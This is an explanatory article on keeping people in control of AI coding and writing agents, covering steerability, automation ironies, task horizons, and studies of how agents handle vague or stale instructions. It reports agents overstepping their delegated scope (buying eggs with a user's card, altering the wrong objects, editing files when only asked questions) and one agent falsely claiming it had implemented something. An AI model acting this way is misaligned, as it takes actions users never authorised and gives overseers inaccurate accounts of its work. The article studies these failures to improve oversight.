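# Keeping people in control of AI agents that produce large volumes of work

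## What a coding or writing agent does, and where a person can intervene

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as file editing, commands and web search. People use agents to write and repair software, draft reports, analyse data and produce mathematical proofs, and at the leading AI companies agents now write most of the code. The person who gave the instruction is usually still responsible for the result, although the agent may have produced it faster than anyone could read it. A growing literature on how much control that person really has draws on software engineering and on much older studies of pilots and plant operators.

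The literature bears on three questions. Can people steer an agent so that the details come out as they want? Can they check its work with the time and effort they can spare? And can they still do both after months or years in which the agent has done work they used to do themselves?

### A small task, from instruction to merge

Suppose a developer maintains the website of a small theatre. Customers who forget their password have to write to the box office, so she starts a coding agent in the folder that holds the site's code and types, "Let customers reset a forgotten password by email. Don't change how login works." *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin, recommends roughly this form of request. The developer names the behaviour a user should see, adds the constraints the agent can't learn from the code,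 and leaves the agent to find the files.

Three layers of software then carry out the instruction. The model reads it and outputs a request to use a tool, for instance to search the files for the word "password". The model cannot run the search itself. A surrounding program, the harness (Claude Code is one), receives the request, checks it against the current permissions and passes it to the operating system, which runs the search. The harness adds the output to the text that the model reads next, and the model chooses another step. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and answers the developer. Everything between the developer's message and that answer is one turn.

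In the theatre's case, the agent might begin its turn by finding the login code and the part of the site that emails ticket confirmations. It then adds a page with a form, a database table for the one-time codes in the reset links, and the text of the email. It also writes tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the site and check the result. One test checks that an expired link fails, but when the agent runs it, the link still works. The error message becomes the model's next input, and the agent changes the code and runs the tests again. All of this happens without further input from the developer. In a similar example in the slides, a two-sentence request to fix the handling of empty searches starts six separate processes, including two test runs.

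The turn ends with a diff, which lists every line the agent added or removed. The developer submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. A maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, reads the pull request and rejects it, sends it back or merges it. Merging makes the change part of the shared code and, at the next release, part of the site that customers use. On a small project, the developer and the maintainer may be the same person.

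A writing agent runs the same loop with other tools. If the theatre's manager wants a report on the season's sales, the agent queries the sales records, searches the web for comparable theatres, and drafts and revises the report. The manager reads the draft as the maintainer reads the diff. The main thing missing is tests, because a program can recompute the report's totals but can't easily check whether its conclusions are fair.

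### Four places to act

Before the run, the developer chooses the task, the wording and the agent's permissions. She can confine the agent to a sandbox, which limits the programs it may start, the files it may touch and the network addresses it may reach. She can put lasting rules in an instruction file that the agent reads in every session. She can also ask for a plan to read before the agent edits anything. *Coding agent fundamentals* treats approving the plan and approving the result as separate decisions that go wrong in different ways. People skim a plan because it reads confidently, and later accept the result because they liked the plan. The slides recommend deciding what evidence would justify accepting the result before there is a diff to review. For the password reset, the developer might require the form to show the same message for known and unknown addresses, since otherwise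 a stranger could use it to find out who has an account.

During the run she can watch and interrupt. If she sees the agent storing the reset codes in readable form, she can correct it with one sentence. After the merge, the same correction takes a second pull request and perhaps an apology to customers. The agent can also stop by itself and ask her to decide something, such as how long a link should stay valid. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a moment a control point, and argues that without control points users can only accept or reject a plan that the agent has already carried out in full.

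An approval request, or permission prompt, is narrower. The harness pauses before one action, such as a command that alters the live customer database, and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. She can prevent damage here but has very little influence over the work, because the prompt concerns a single command and the design behind it is already in place.

Review comes last. The maintainer can see the whole change and does not have to decide within seconds. But the agent has already made every choice that nobody else made, and changing one may mean redoing the work that depends on it.

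### Directability

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), written about two decades before coding agents existed, names two properties that designers have to build into automated systems from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. In practice, directability depends on observability, because users can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed.

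Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) argued in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* that joint activity requires people to agree to work together, have common ground, and be able to predict and direct one another. They defined directability as the capacity to deliberately assess and modify the other parties' actions "as conditions and priorities change". By this definition, an agent that follows its first instruction exactly but can't be redirected until it has finished is not very directable.

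Their main tool for directability was the policy, a rule that people can change while the system runs, without writing new code, and that constrains the system whether or not it cooperates. Permissions in a harness work this way. If the rules forbid a command, the harness blocks it whatever the model outputs. Policies work well for setting limits but much less well for conveying preferences. For example, no permission setting will make the agent put the reset code where the maintainer would have put it.

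Klein and colleagues also described problems that remain. An agent that adapts more to its user may become harder to predict. Airline pilots on highly automated flight decks sometimes wondered what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Fixed thresholds for alerting a person tend to trigger too early, so that the machine interrupts constantly, or too late, when the trouble is already advanced. Anyone who sets the rules for permission prompts faces the same trade-off. Coordination also takes time and energy, which both the person and the agent have to keep to a minimum.

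Matthew Johnson and colleagues later made observability, predictability and directability the three central requirements of coactive design, a method that starts from how people and machines depend on each other in a task. For the theatre's developer, observability means seeing that the agent is about to alter the customer table. Predictability means being able to trust that a request about passwords won't change the ticket prices. Directability means being able to have the new code moved before the agent builds on it.

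Recent papers on coding agents often call the same property steerability. Wang and colleagues propose a way to measure it. Let a person intervene at a control point, record the sequence of actions τ′ that the agent then takes, and compare it with a reference sequence τ* that reflects the change the person intended:

S = E[ sim(τ′, τ*) ]

Here sim is a measure of similarity and E is the average over control points and interventions. The average includes only control points that the agent exposes, so an agent that offers one trivial choice and honours it would score well. A second measure partly corrects for this by comparing the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration of the task. Both measures need a reference for what should have happened, which takes a lot of work to produce for open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents do not yet have a principled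 way to choose which moments are worth exposing.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Directability lets a person intervene, but it doesn't ensure that the person will notice when to intervene or know what to do. The classic treatment of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where automatic systems ran the process and human operators monitored them and took over when something went wrong. The designers had automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, but had left those same people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.

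Part of Bainbridge's argument is that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance experiments, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when little is happening. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper objection is that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, it is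 unclear on what basis the operator should judge them.

The other part concerns skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators are asked to take over when something is already wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge also depends on use, because people recall what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process. Someone who has been monitoring and has to take over at once lacks that feel for its state.

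Former manual operators lose their skill, and their successors never gain it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of the older generation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a retrospective paper, says that people who monitor the work without being skilled in it would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

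Some of this applies to software better than the rest. A process operator may have minutes or seconds to act, but a pull request stays as it is until someone reads it, and a maintainer can run the code, ask a colleague or come back tomorrow. The half-hour limit therefore applies far more to watching an agent work than to review, and only loosely even there, since an agent at work fills the screen with text. The point about competence applies almost unchanged, as does one of Bainbridge's remedies. Bainbridge says that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. Checking also adds work, and Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

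Bainbridge's claim that operators lose skill without practice is a well-argued hypothesis. She cites studies that compare experienced with inexperienced operators, but none that followed the same people as their skill faded. She proposes regular hands-on practice and simulator training as remedies, and concludes that, ironically, the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the most spending on human training.

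### How much work one turn can hold

The amount of work that an agent can complete before a person sees it has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by the estimated time skilled people need for it. In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

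In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, and that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. The figure is therefore not the time an agent can work alone. A task at the current horizon would take a skilled person about a working week. The agent may return it to a supervisor the same afternoon, and on the measured odds the agent is as likely to have failed as to have succeeded.

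The trend is more certain than any single estimate. METR's time horizon estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

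Agents also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for it, and according to Faisal, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though the best model's work came close. Faisal also reports an estimate by the investor Ramez Naam, based on data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their internal use. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real workplace tasks at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, less than a thirtieth of what METR's chart would imply. His estimate deserves less weight than METR's measurements, but OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the easily verified tasks in METR's original set.

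## How a short instruction leaves most decisions to the agent

The theatre developer instructed the agent to let customers reset a forgotten password by email and to leave login as it is. The agent still has to decide many things, such as how many links one person may request in an hour, whether a second request cancels the first link, and whether box-office staff can use the same page. Even the requirement to leave login as it is needs interpretation. Many sites sign a customer out on every device after a reset, and someone could fairly object that this changes how login works.

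A longer instruction would settle some of these questions but not all, partly because the developer doesn't know in advance which ones will come up. If she wrote the code herself, she would answer each one as she reached it. When an agent writes the code, it reaches them first, and in most cases it picks an answer and carries on.

### How one assumption spreads

Suppose the agent sees a column of email addresses in the customer table and assumes that each address belongs to one account. This is false at this theatre, where some couples share an address but have separate accounts and season tickets. The agent builds a table that stores reset codes by email address. It writes a page that looks up a single account for each address, and an email that doesn't identify the account. Its tests all pass because it gives every test customer a different address. When a customer with a shared address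 asks for a reset link, the site resets whichever account the database returns first.

One sentence from the developer would have prevented this before the run, if she had thought of it, and would still have been enough while the agent was reading the code. Once the agent has finished, a correction has to change the table, the page, the email and the tests. After release, someone also has to repair live data and write to the customers whose passwords the site changed by mistake. At each stage, more work depends on the same assumption. Long turns are harder to control in detail than short ones mainly because more work builds up before a person sees any of it.

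The same thing happens in a long written report. A theatre's manager asks for a report on the season's sales, with a comparison to similar theatres. The agent has to decide whether a ticket counts on the day of purchase or the day of the performance, whether to count sponsors' free tickets, and which theatres are similar. If it counts by day of purchase, sales appear to have fallen, because many regular customers bought this season's tickets before the season began. In later chapters, the agent attributes the fall to higher prices, finds that other theatres did better, and recommends a discount. If the manager then objects to the counting rule, the agent can correct the sales table in seconds, but the explanation, comparison and recommendation are all based on a fall that didn't happen.

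Outdated information can be harder to notice in prose than in code. When a programmer changes a definition, a test may fail or the program may crash, and the failure points to the parts that relied on the old definition. When a figure in a report changes, a sentence on page 30 that relies on the old figure still reads as well as it did before. Other errors in reports are also easy to miss. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the case of a A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department with the help of a language model. The report contained fabricated academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found them only after publication.

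### Fifty unstated choices

A small calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how quickly this adds up. Suppose a task involves 50 choices that the instruction doesn't mention, and the agent's answer to each matches the user's wish with probability 0.98. If the choices are independent, the probability that all of them match is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So in almost two tasks out of three, the user would find at least one thing she didn't want, even though the agent gets only one choice in fifty wrong on average. With 100 choices per task, the agent would get every choice right in only 13% of tasks. To get all 50 right in nine tasks out of ten, it would have to get each one right about 99.8% of the time.

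How often a task matches completely depends heavily on the independence assumption. If all 50 choices followed from a single question that the agent reads correctly 98% of the time, 98% of tasks would match completely and the other 2% would be wrong on every choice. If instead every task contained exactly one mismatch, the agent would still be right on 98% of choices but would never deliver a task that matched completely. Real work probably lies between the independent case and the single-question case, because one misunderstanding tends to produce several wrong choices, as the shared addresses did. Compared with independent errors, such clustering produces more complete matches but also more mismatches in each of the remaining tasks.

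The calculation also assumes that every choice matters equally, that the agent catches none of its own mistakes, and that the user has a preference about each of the 50 choices, though she may not care about most.

### Who decides what in practice

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) is the largest public measurement of how users and an agent divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the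 planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

A typical session had about four turns. Each user message led to around ten actions and 2,400 words from Claude on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred actions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Users whom the model rated as experts in the task succeeded more often than novices. Each of their messages led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

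These shares depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. Anthropic checked some of its classifications against automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for type of work, but it is little evidence about who made a decision. Anthropic adds that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. The model's reading is probably also biased towards visible decisions. A model can easily detect that the user chose email over text messages, but it is less likely to list "one account per address", which nobody discussed. If so, the true share of execution decisions that users make is lower than 20%. The analysis also leaves out non-interactive use, a substantial part of the total, in which people presumably decide even less.

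A count of decisions doesn't show whether the agent's choices were the ones the user wanted. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the measure of steerability described earlier, have a companion measure for this, which they call task alignment:

G = sim(z_H, z_C)

Here z_H is the specification the user had in mind, z_C is the one the agent formed from the instruction, and sim again measures similarity. Steerability concerns the next stage, after the user has noticed a difference and intervened.

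Both measures are hard to apply. Someone has to write down z_H, but users often have expectations they never put into words, and they change their minds partway through. The agent's z_C is internal, so researchers have to infer it from what the agent writes or does. Choosing a similarity measure is also awkward. Wang and colleagues suggest word overlap as one option, but "one account per address" and "several accounts per address" overlap almost completely despite their different meanings. For steerability, researchers need a realistic sample of the interventions people would make. Studies with real users are expensive, and simulated users tend to be too similar and too cooperative. Wang and colleagues also suggest simpler counts, such as how many turns it takes to recover what the user meant and how often the user has to step in.

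### What agents do with a gap

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the correct action for each task in advance, so they did not have to guess what a user intended. They built 69 routine tasks in running software, such as deleting an outdated branch of the code or restarting a test server. They worded each task in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague, without changing the environment or the correct action. The agents ran without asking anyone to approve their commands, and a program compared the state of the system before and after.

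Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong object or went further than the task required in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. Vagueness about the target was the main cause. When the instruction named the target exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which it acted, compared with 9% when the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Part of that fall is built into the test, since a guess among several objects will usually be wrong. But the agents could have stopped or asked, and they still acted in 60% of runs when the target was vague, compared with 71% when it was exact. Telling them that the task was on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo, made almost no difference to whether they acted.

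How often an agent asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in its maker's own harness but in 10.5% in another. Several of these models are small, and Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote ambiguous instructions, so the rates are weak evidence of how often today's best agents go wrong in ordinary use. Agents also coped much better with a vaguely worded action than with a vaguely identified object, and this practical lesson is more likely to hold.

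Stating the limits of a task helps too. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. When the experimenters removed that statement, the rate of unrequested actions rose to 17.1%.

### Why a longer instruction is only a partial remedy

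If gaps in the instruction cause the trouble, people can try to fill them before the run. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested what happens to the work when people specify more of its structure. Agents had to build the server side of a web application from scratch, always with the same 19 operations on articles, comments, user profiles and the like. At the lowest level, the prompt fixed only the web framework, the ready-made code that handles requests. Higher levels added up to three further requirements: a particular division of the code into layers, a specific database, and a specific library for accessing it. The same 291 checks tested the behaviour of every result, and separate programs checked whether the agent had met the structural requirements.

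Eight combinations of agent and model did reasonably well at the lowest level, but at the highest level they scored 30 percentage points lower on average, with losses from about 14 to about 45 points. Dente and colleagues call this constraint decay. The agents mostly built what the prompt prescribed, but the result worked less well. Even without any penalty for breaking the structural rules, the average loss was 28 points, so forgotten or ignored constraints explain little of it.

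Part of the loss probably comes from extra work rather than difficulty following instructions. Naming a database engine had the largest effect, 14 to 19 points, and a program that has to use a real database has more ways to fail than one free to use the simplest form of storage. Requiring the library made almost no difference on average. One model, GPT-5.2, did better at the highest level than one level below, perhaps because the extra requirement clarified how it should access the data.

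The results also resemble the fifty-choices calculation. The best combination passed 79% of the checks at the highest level, but only 8% of its runs passed all of them. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, is about a year old, and current models would very likely score higher. The results suggest that the theatre's developer will usually get the structure she asks for if she writes a page of structural requirements, but she should also test the behaviour more carefully.

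### What changes when the agent does more alone

To study failures outside the laboratory, Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, covering 2016 to 2026, and sorted them into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. They coded 453 as low autonomy, where a person took part in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system led and the person delegated, approved or watched. An incident can appear in more than one row of the table, and each percentage is a share of the incidents at that autonomy level.

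| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Nobody can tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
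| An error goes unnoticed until it affects later work or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody can undo or repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
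| The user becomes dependent on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All 12 kinds of failure occur at both low and high autonomy, and going beyond the request accounts for the same share of incidents at each level. But the share of failures that became visible too late for anyone to stop them rises from 1% at low autonomy to 22% at high autonomy. In one low-autonomy case of going beyond the request, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could throw the picture away. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card.

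These counts describe what the press and the databases recorded, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from them about how common each failure is. Severe and newsworthy cases are probably over-represented. The corpus also includes companion chatbots, voice assistants and a car on autopilot, so it isn't a sample of coding or writing agents. Most high-autonomy incidents come from recent years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The late-discovery result is still believable because it follows almost directly from what autonomy means. If an agent acts between two points of human involvement, people tend to learn of the action afterwards.

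### The case for leaving the details to the agent

Many developers would reply that delegating details is the purpose of an agent. Someone who has to settle all 50 choices has saved little work by delegating, and for most of them any sensible answer will do. Anthropic's figures fit this reply fairly well. Users make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to the agent, which looks like a deliberate division of labour. The most expert users, who could specify the most, also get the most work out of each message. On this view, an unstated choice matters only if the user would have cared about it, and models should recognise those choices more reliably as they improve.

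According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than the company's earlier models. It fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result, where earlier models were more likely to assume. OpenAI's September *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and the flags concern serious misconduct more than details that differ from what the user wanted.

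Independent work from autumn 2026 is less favourable, though it mostly concerns other models or measures other things. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of unwanted actions by coding agents, found that agents often change more than the user asked, usually without any visible sign. Better tools and permission rules reduced such behaviour by up to 52% without hurting task performance. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build or improve another agent to match a written requirement. When improving an existing agent, no model closed more than an average of 5% of the remaining gap to the target. That result reflects limited skill as well as misread intentions.

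Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each partway through, and had a language model play the user from there. They tested Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Overreach was low, averaging about 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. But in one set of conversations, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, and never requested a change. Terra edited files anyway in 6% of these conversations, DeepSeek in 15% and Kimi in 31%. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." A human who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three because the agent had changed only comments or documentation, so the rate of edits that users would mind is probably lower than these figures.

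These results suggest that the newest models follow explicit instructions and limits better than earlier models did. They don't show how much better the models have become at guessing unstated wishes, because none of these studies gave the same incomplete instructions to successive generations of models. Wang and colleagues doubt that capability alone can close the gap. More complex tasks involve more decisions, many of which depend on personal taste, an organisation's habits or facts that only one person knows. A better model would be more likely to check whether the theatre's customers share addresses, because the answer is in the database, but it may find no record of whether the manager wants to count sponsors' free tickets.

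Stopping to ask questions also delays the work, and users disagree about how often an agent should do it. OpenAI warns that Astra may stop for an answer when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. For developers who find this annoying, the guide offers one prompt telling the model to "bias towards action" and another telling it to treat phrases like "can you..." as instructions to do the work. Under the second prompt, an agent asked "can you make the link expire sooner?" should edit the code, even if the developer only wanted to know whether it was possible.

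## Steering an agent while it works

The theatre's developer can direct the agent in several ways before, during and after a turn, so she doesn't have to settle everything in her first message. These methods differ in how much she can see when she uses them and how much work a correction would undo.

| Method | What the developer sees | What she can still change | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
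| Instruction file | Her own rules | Everything, since work hasn't started | The agent skips some rules, and others go out of date |
| Plan agreed first | A summary of the intended work | Everything, by revising the plan | The agent may write it before it has read enough |
| Question from the agent | One choice, often with options | That choice and what will depend on it | The agent has to notice that it is making an assumption |
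| Message during the run | The agent's latest steps | Work still to come | She has to be watching, and the message may arrive too late |
| Interruption | The agent's latest steps | The rest of the turn | The agent loses unfinished work |
| Undo | Work already done | Files, and usually little else | Effects outside the project remain |

### Standing instructions and plans

An instruction file takes little effort because the developer writes each rule only once, but it is harder to tell whether a rule works. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nothing in the file confirms that the agent followed a given rule, so a missed rule may go unnoticed.

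Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied whether agents followed written instructions in 268 software projects. They used a language model to extract the rules from instruction files and write a small program to check each one, then ran these programs on changes that agents had made. Of the 2,053 rules they could check, agents followed 54% every time the rule applied and never followed 37%. Few rules fell in between, partly because half came up three times or fewer, but the split remained among rules with at least five relevant changes. The exact percentages are less reliable, because 27 of the 94 checking programs that the researchers examined by hand didn't test their rule correctly. Many other rules can't be checked from the code at all. For example, code looks the same whether or not the agent ran the tests before finishing.

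Agents can also follow a rule too faithfully. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its code and forgets the file. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each added a feature to every project, and they followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those runs this broke tests that had passed before. Agents ignore many rules in real projects, but they could hardly overlook the rule here because every task forced a choice between the two conventions.

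Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how models learn to rank their inputs. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. AI companies train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. The researchers then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%. But they only tested cases in which the file was out of date. If a team had just adopted a new rule and not yet converted its code, the same sentence would presumably make agents copy the old convention. Asking agents to report each inconsistency is useful in both cases.

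A plan gives the developer something specific to correct while corrections still take little work. But an agent that plans before it has read much of the code can't mention decisions it hasn't discovered yet. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 runs in which the model Qwen3-coder tried to fix reported bugs. In the runs where it edited the source code, its first edit came at a median of 60% of the way through. Before that, it mostly read files, reproduced the bug and ran commands.

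The researchers then paused agents just before that first edit and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the record so far and write a repair plan. In one harness, this improved the rate of solved tasks by 16.8%. Plans written earlier had too little of the investigation to draw on, while later plans had to overturn work the agent had already built on. Part of the gain probably comes from the second model's ability, and no people took part. But the timing argument also applies to a developer, whose best chance to correct a plan is after the agent has read the code and before it changes anything. For a new feature, that moment may come earlier than it does for a bug.

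### When an agent should ask

A question from the agent interrupts the developer, and an unasked question may leave her with something to repair. If p is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, R the cost of repairing the work if it is, and C the cost of interrupting her, asking is worthwhile when

p × R > C

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) traces this kind of reasoning to Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh expected benefits and drawbacks when deciding whether to act or consult its user.

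Suppose the agent assumes that each email address belongs to one account and estimates a 10% chance that this is wrong. Interrupting the developer to ask would take 10 minutes of her time, including the time to get back into her own work. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the maintainer is sure to catch the mistake in review, the repair takes an hour. The expected repair time is then 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes, which is less than the interruption would take, so the agent should continue. If nobody notices until customers complain, the repair takes eight hours, the expected repair time is 48 minutes, and the agent should ask.

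Usually nobody knows in advance whether review will catch the mistake. If the chance is 75%, the average repair takes

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 480 = 165 minutes

and the expected cost of continuing is 16.5 minutes, so the agent should ask. At this repair cost, asking pays whenever p is above 10/165, or about 6%. An agent whose work gets a weak review should therefore ask more often than one whose work gets a careful review.

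Under this rule, an agent can also skip questions about small choices that would be worth asking together. In the earlier calculation, each of 50 unstated choices had a 2% chance of being wrong. If each repair takes an hour, the expected repair time is 1.2 minutes per choice, too little to justify interrupting the developer with any single question. For all 50 choices, the expected repair time is an hour. If the developer could answer all the questions from one list in less time than that, the list would be worth sending. But the agent would have to know the questions before it started, and it often doesn't.

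The least reliable number is p. An agent that never considers shared addresses in effect sets p to zero and carries on, however large the repair would be. Better estimates of R and C won't prevent this, because the agent hasn't noticed that it is making an assumption.

Asking and guessing are also not the only options, since the agent can look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang model this with a probability p that the answer exists in the records and a probability α that one search finds it if it does. (This p is not the one in the inequality above.) After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

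q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the chance of finding the answer is 40% on the first search, 33% on the second and 25% on the third. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so asking eventually becomes better than searching again. An agent with other work may benefit from asking sooner, because it can continue while the developer answers. When several agents share one person, whether a question is worth her time also depends on which other questions are waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a method that took pairs of tasks into account had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the agents know all the probabilities and that the person's answers are always correct.

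How quickly an answer to an agent's question loses its value depends on what information the agent was missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at set points during 84 task variants with incomplete instructions. On one set of short tasks, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, almost as often as with full instructions (80%). The success rate fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% at 70%, no better than for agents that never got the information. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly, but even an early answer recovered only about half of the performance lost to the missing information. Some of these figures rest on very few tasks.

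The models did not choose good moments to ask questions on their own. In 300 further sessions where they could ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and their first question came about halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

In the inequality, the chance of a wrong assumption falls while the agent reads, and the work needed to repair one rises once it starts to build. This again favours asking after the agent has investigated and before it edits. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tested agents that build new software from a client's incomplete requirements. Both models it compared did better when they asked all their questions before coding than when they could keep asking as they worked. One possible reason is that new answers repeatedly disrupted what the agent had already decided.

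### Messages, interruptions and undo

Once the agent is working, the developer can send it a message without stopping it. In Claude Code, the agent reads the message as soon as the tools it is running have finished, often within the same turn. An interruption discards the rest of the turn. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends messages for corrections that can wait a moment, and interruptions for cases where the agent crosses a boundary, such as writing outside its assigned folder. It also advises telling the agent that no restart is needed, because an ambiguous message can lead it to throw away finished work. A message is enough to ask for the reset codes to go in a different table. But if the agent is running a command that deletes the customer table, the developer needs to interrupt, because the agent would not read a message until the command had finished.

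Undoing an agent's work is easiest when the harness is set up for it in advance. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) logs each file operation and the file's earlier content, so one command can restore it. The log doesn't include files that change as a side effect of other commands, such as installing a package. The assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) puts each task on its own branch, a separate line of changes, so the user can discard a whole task at once.

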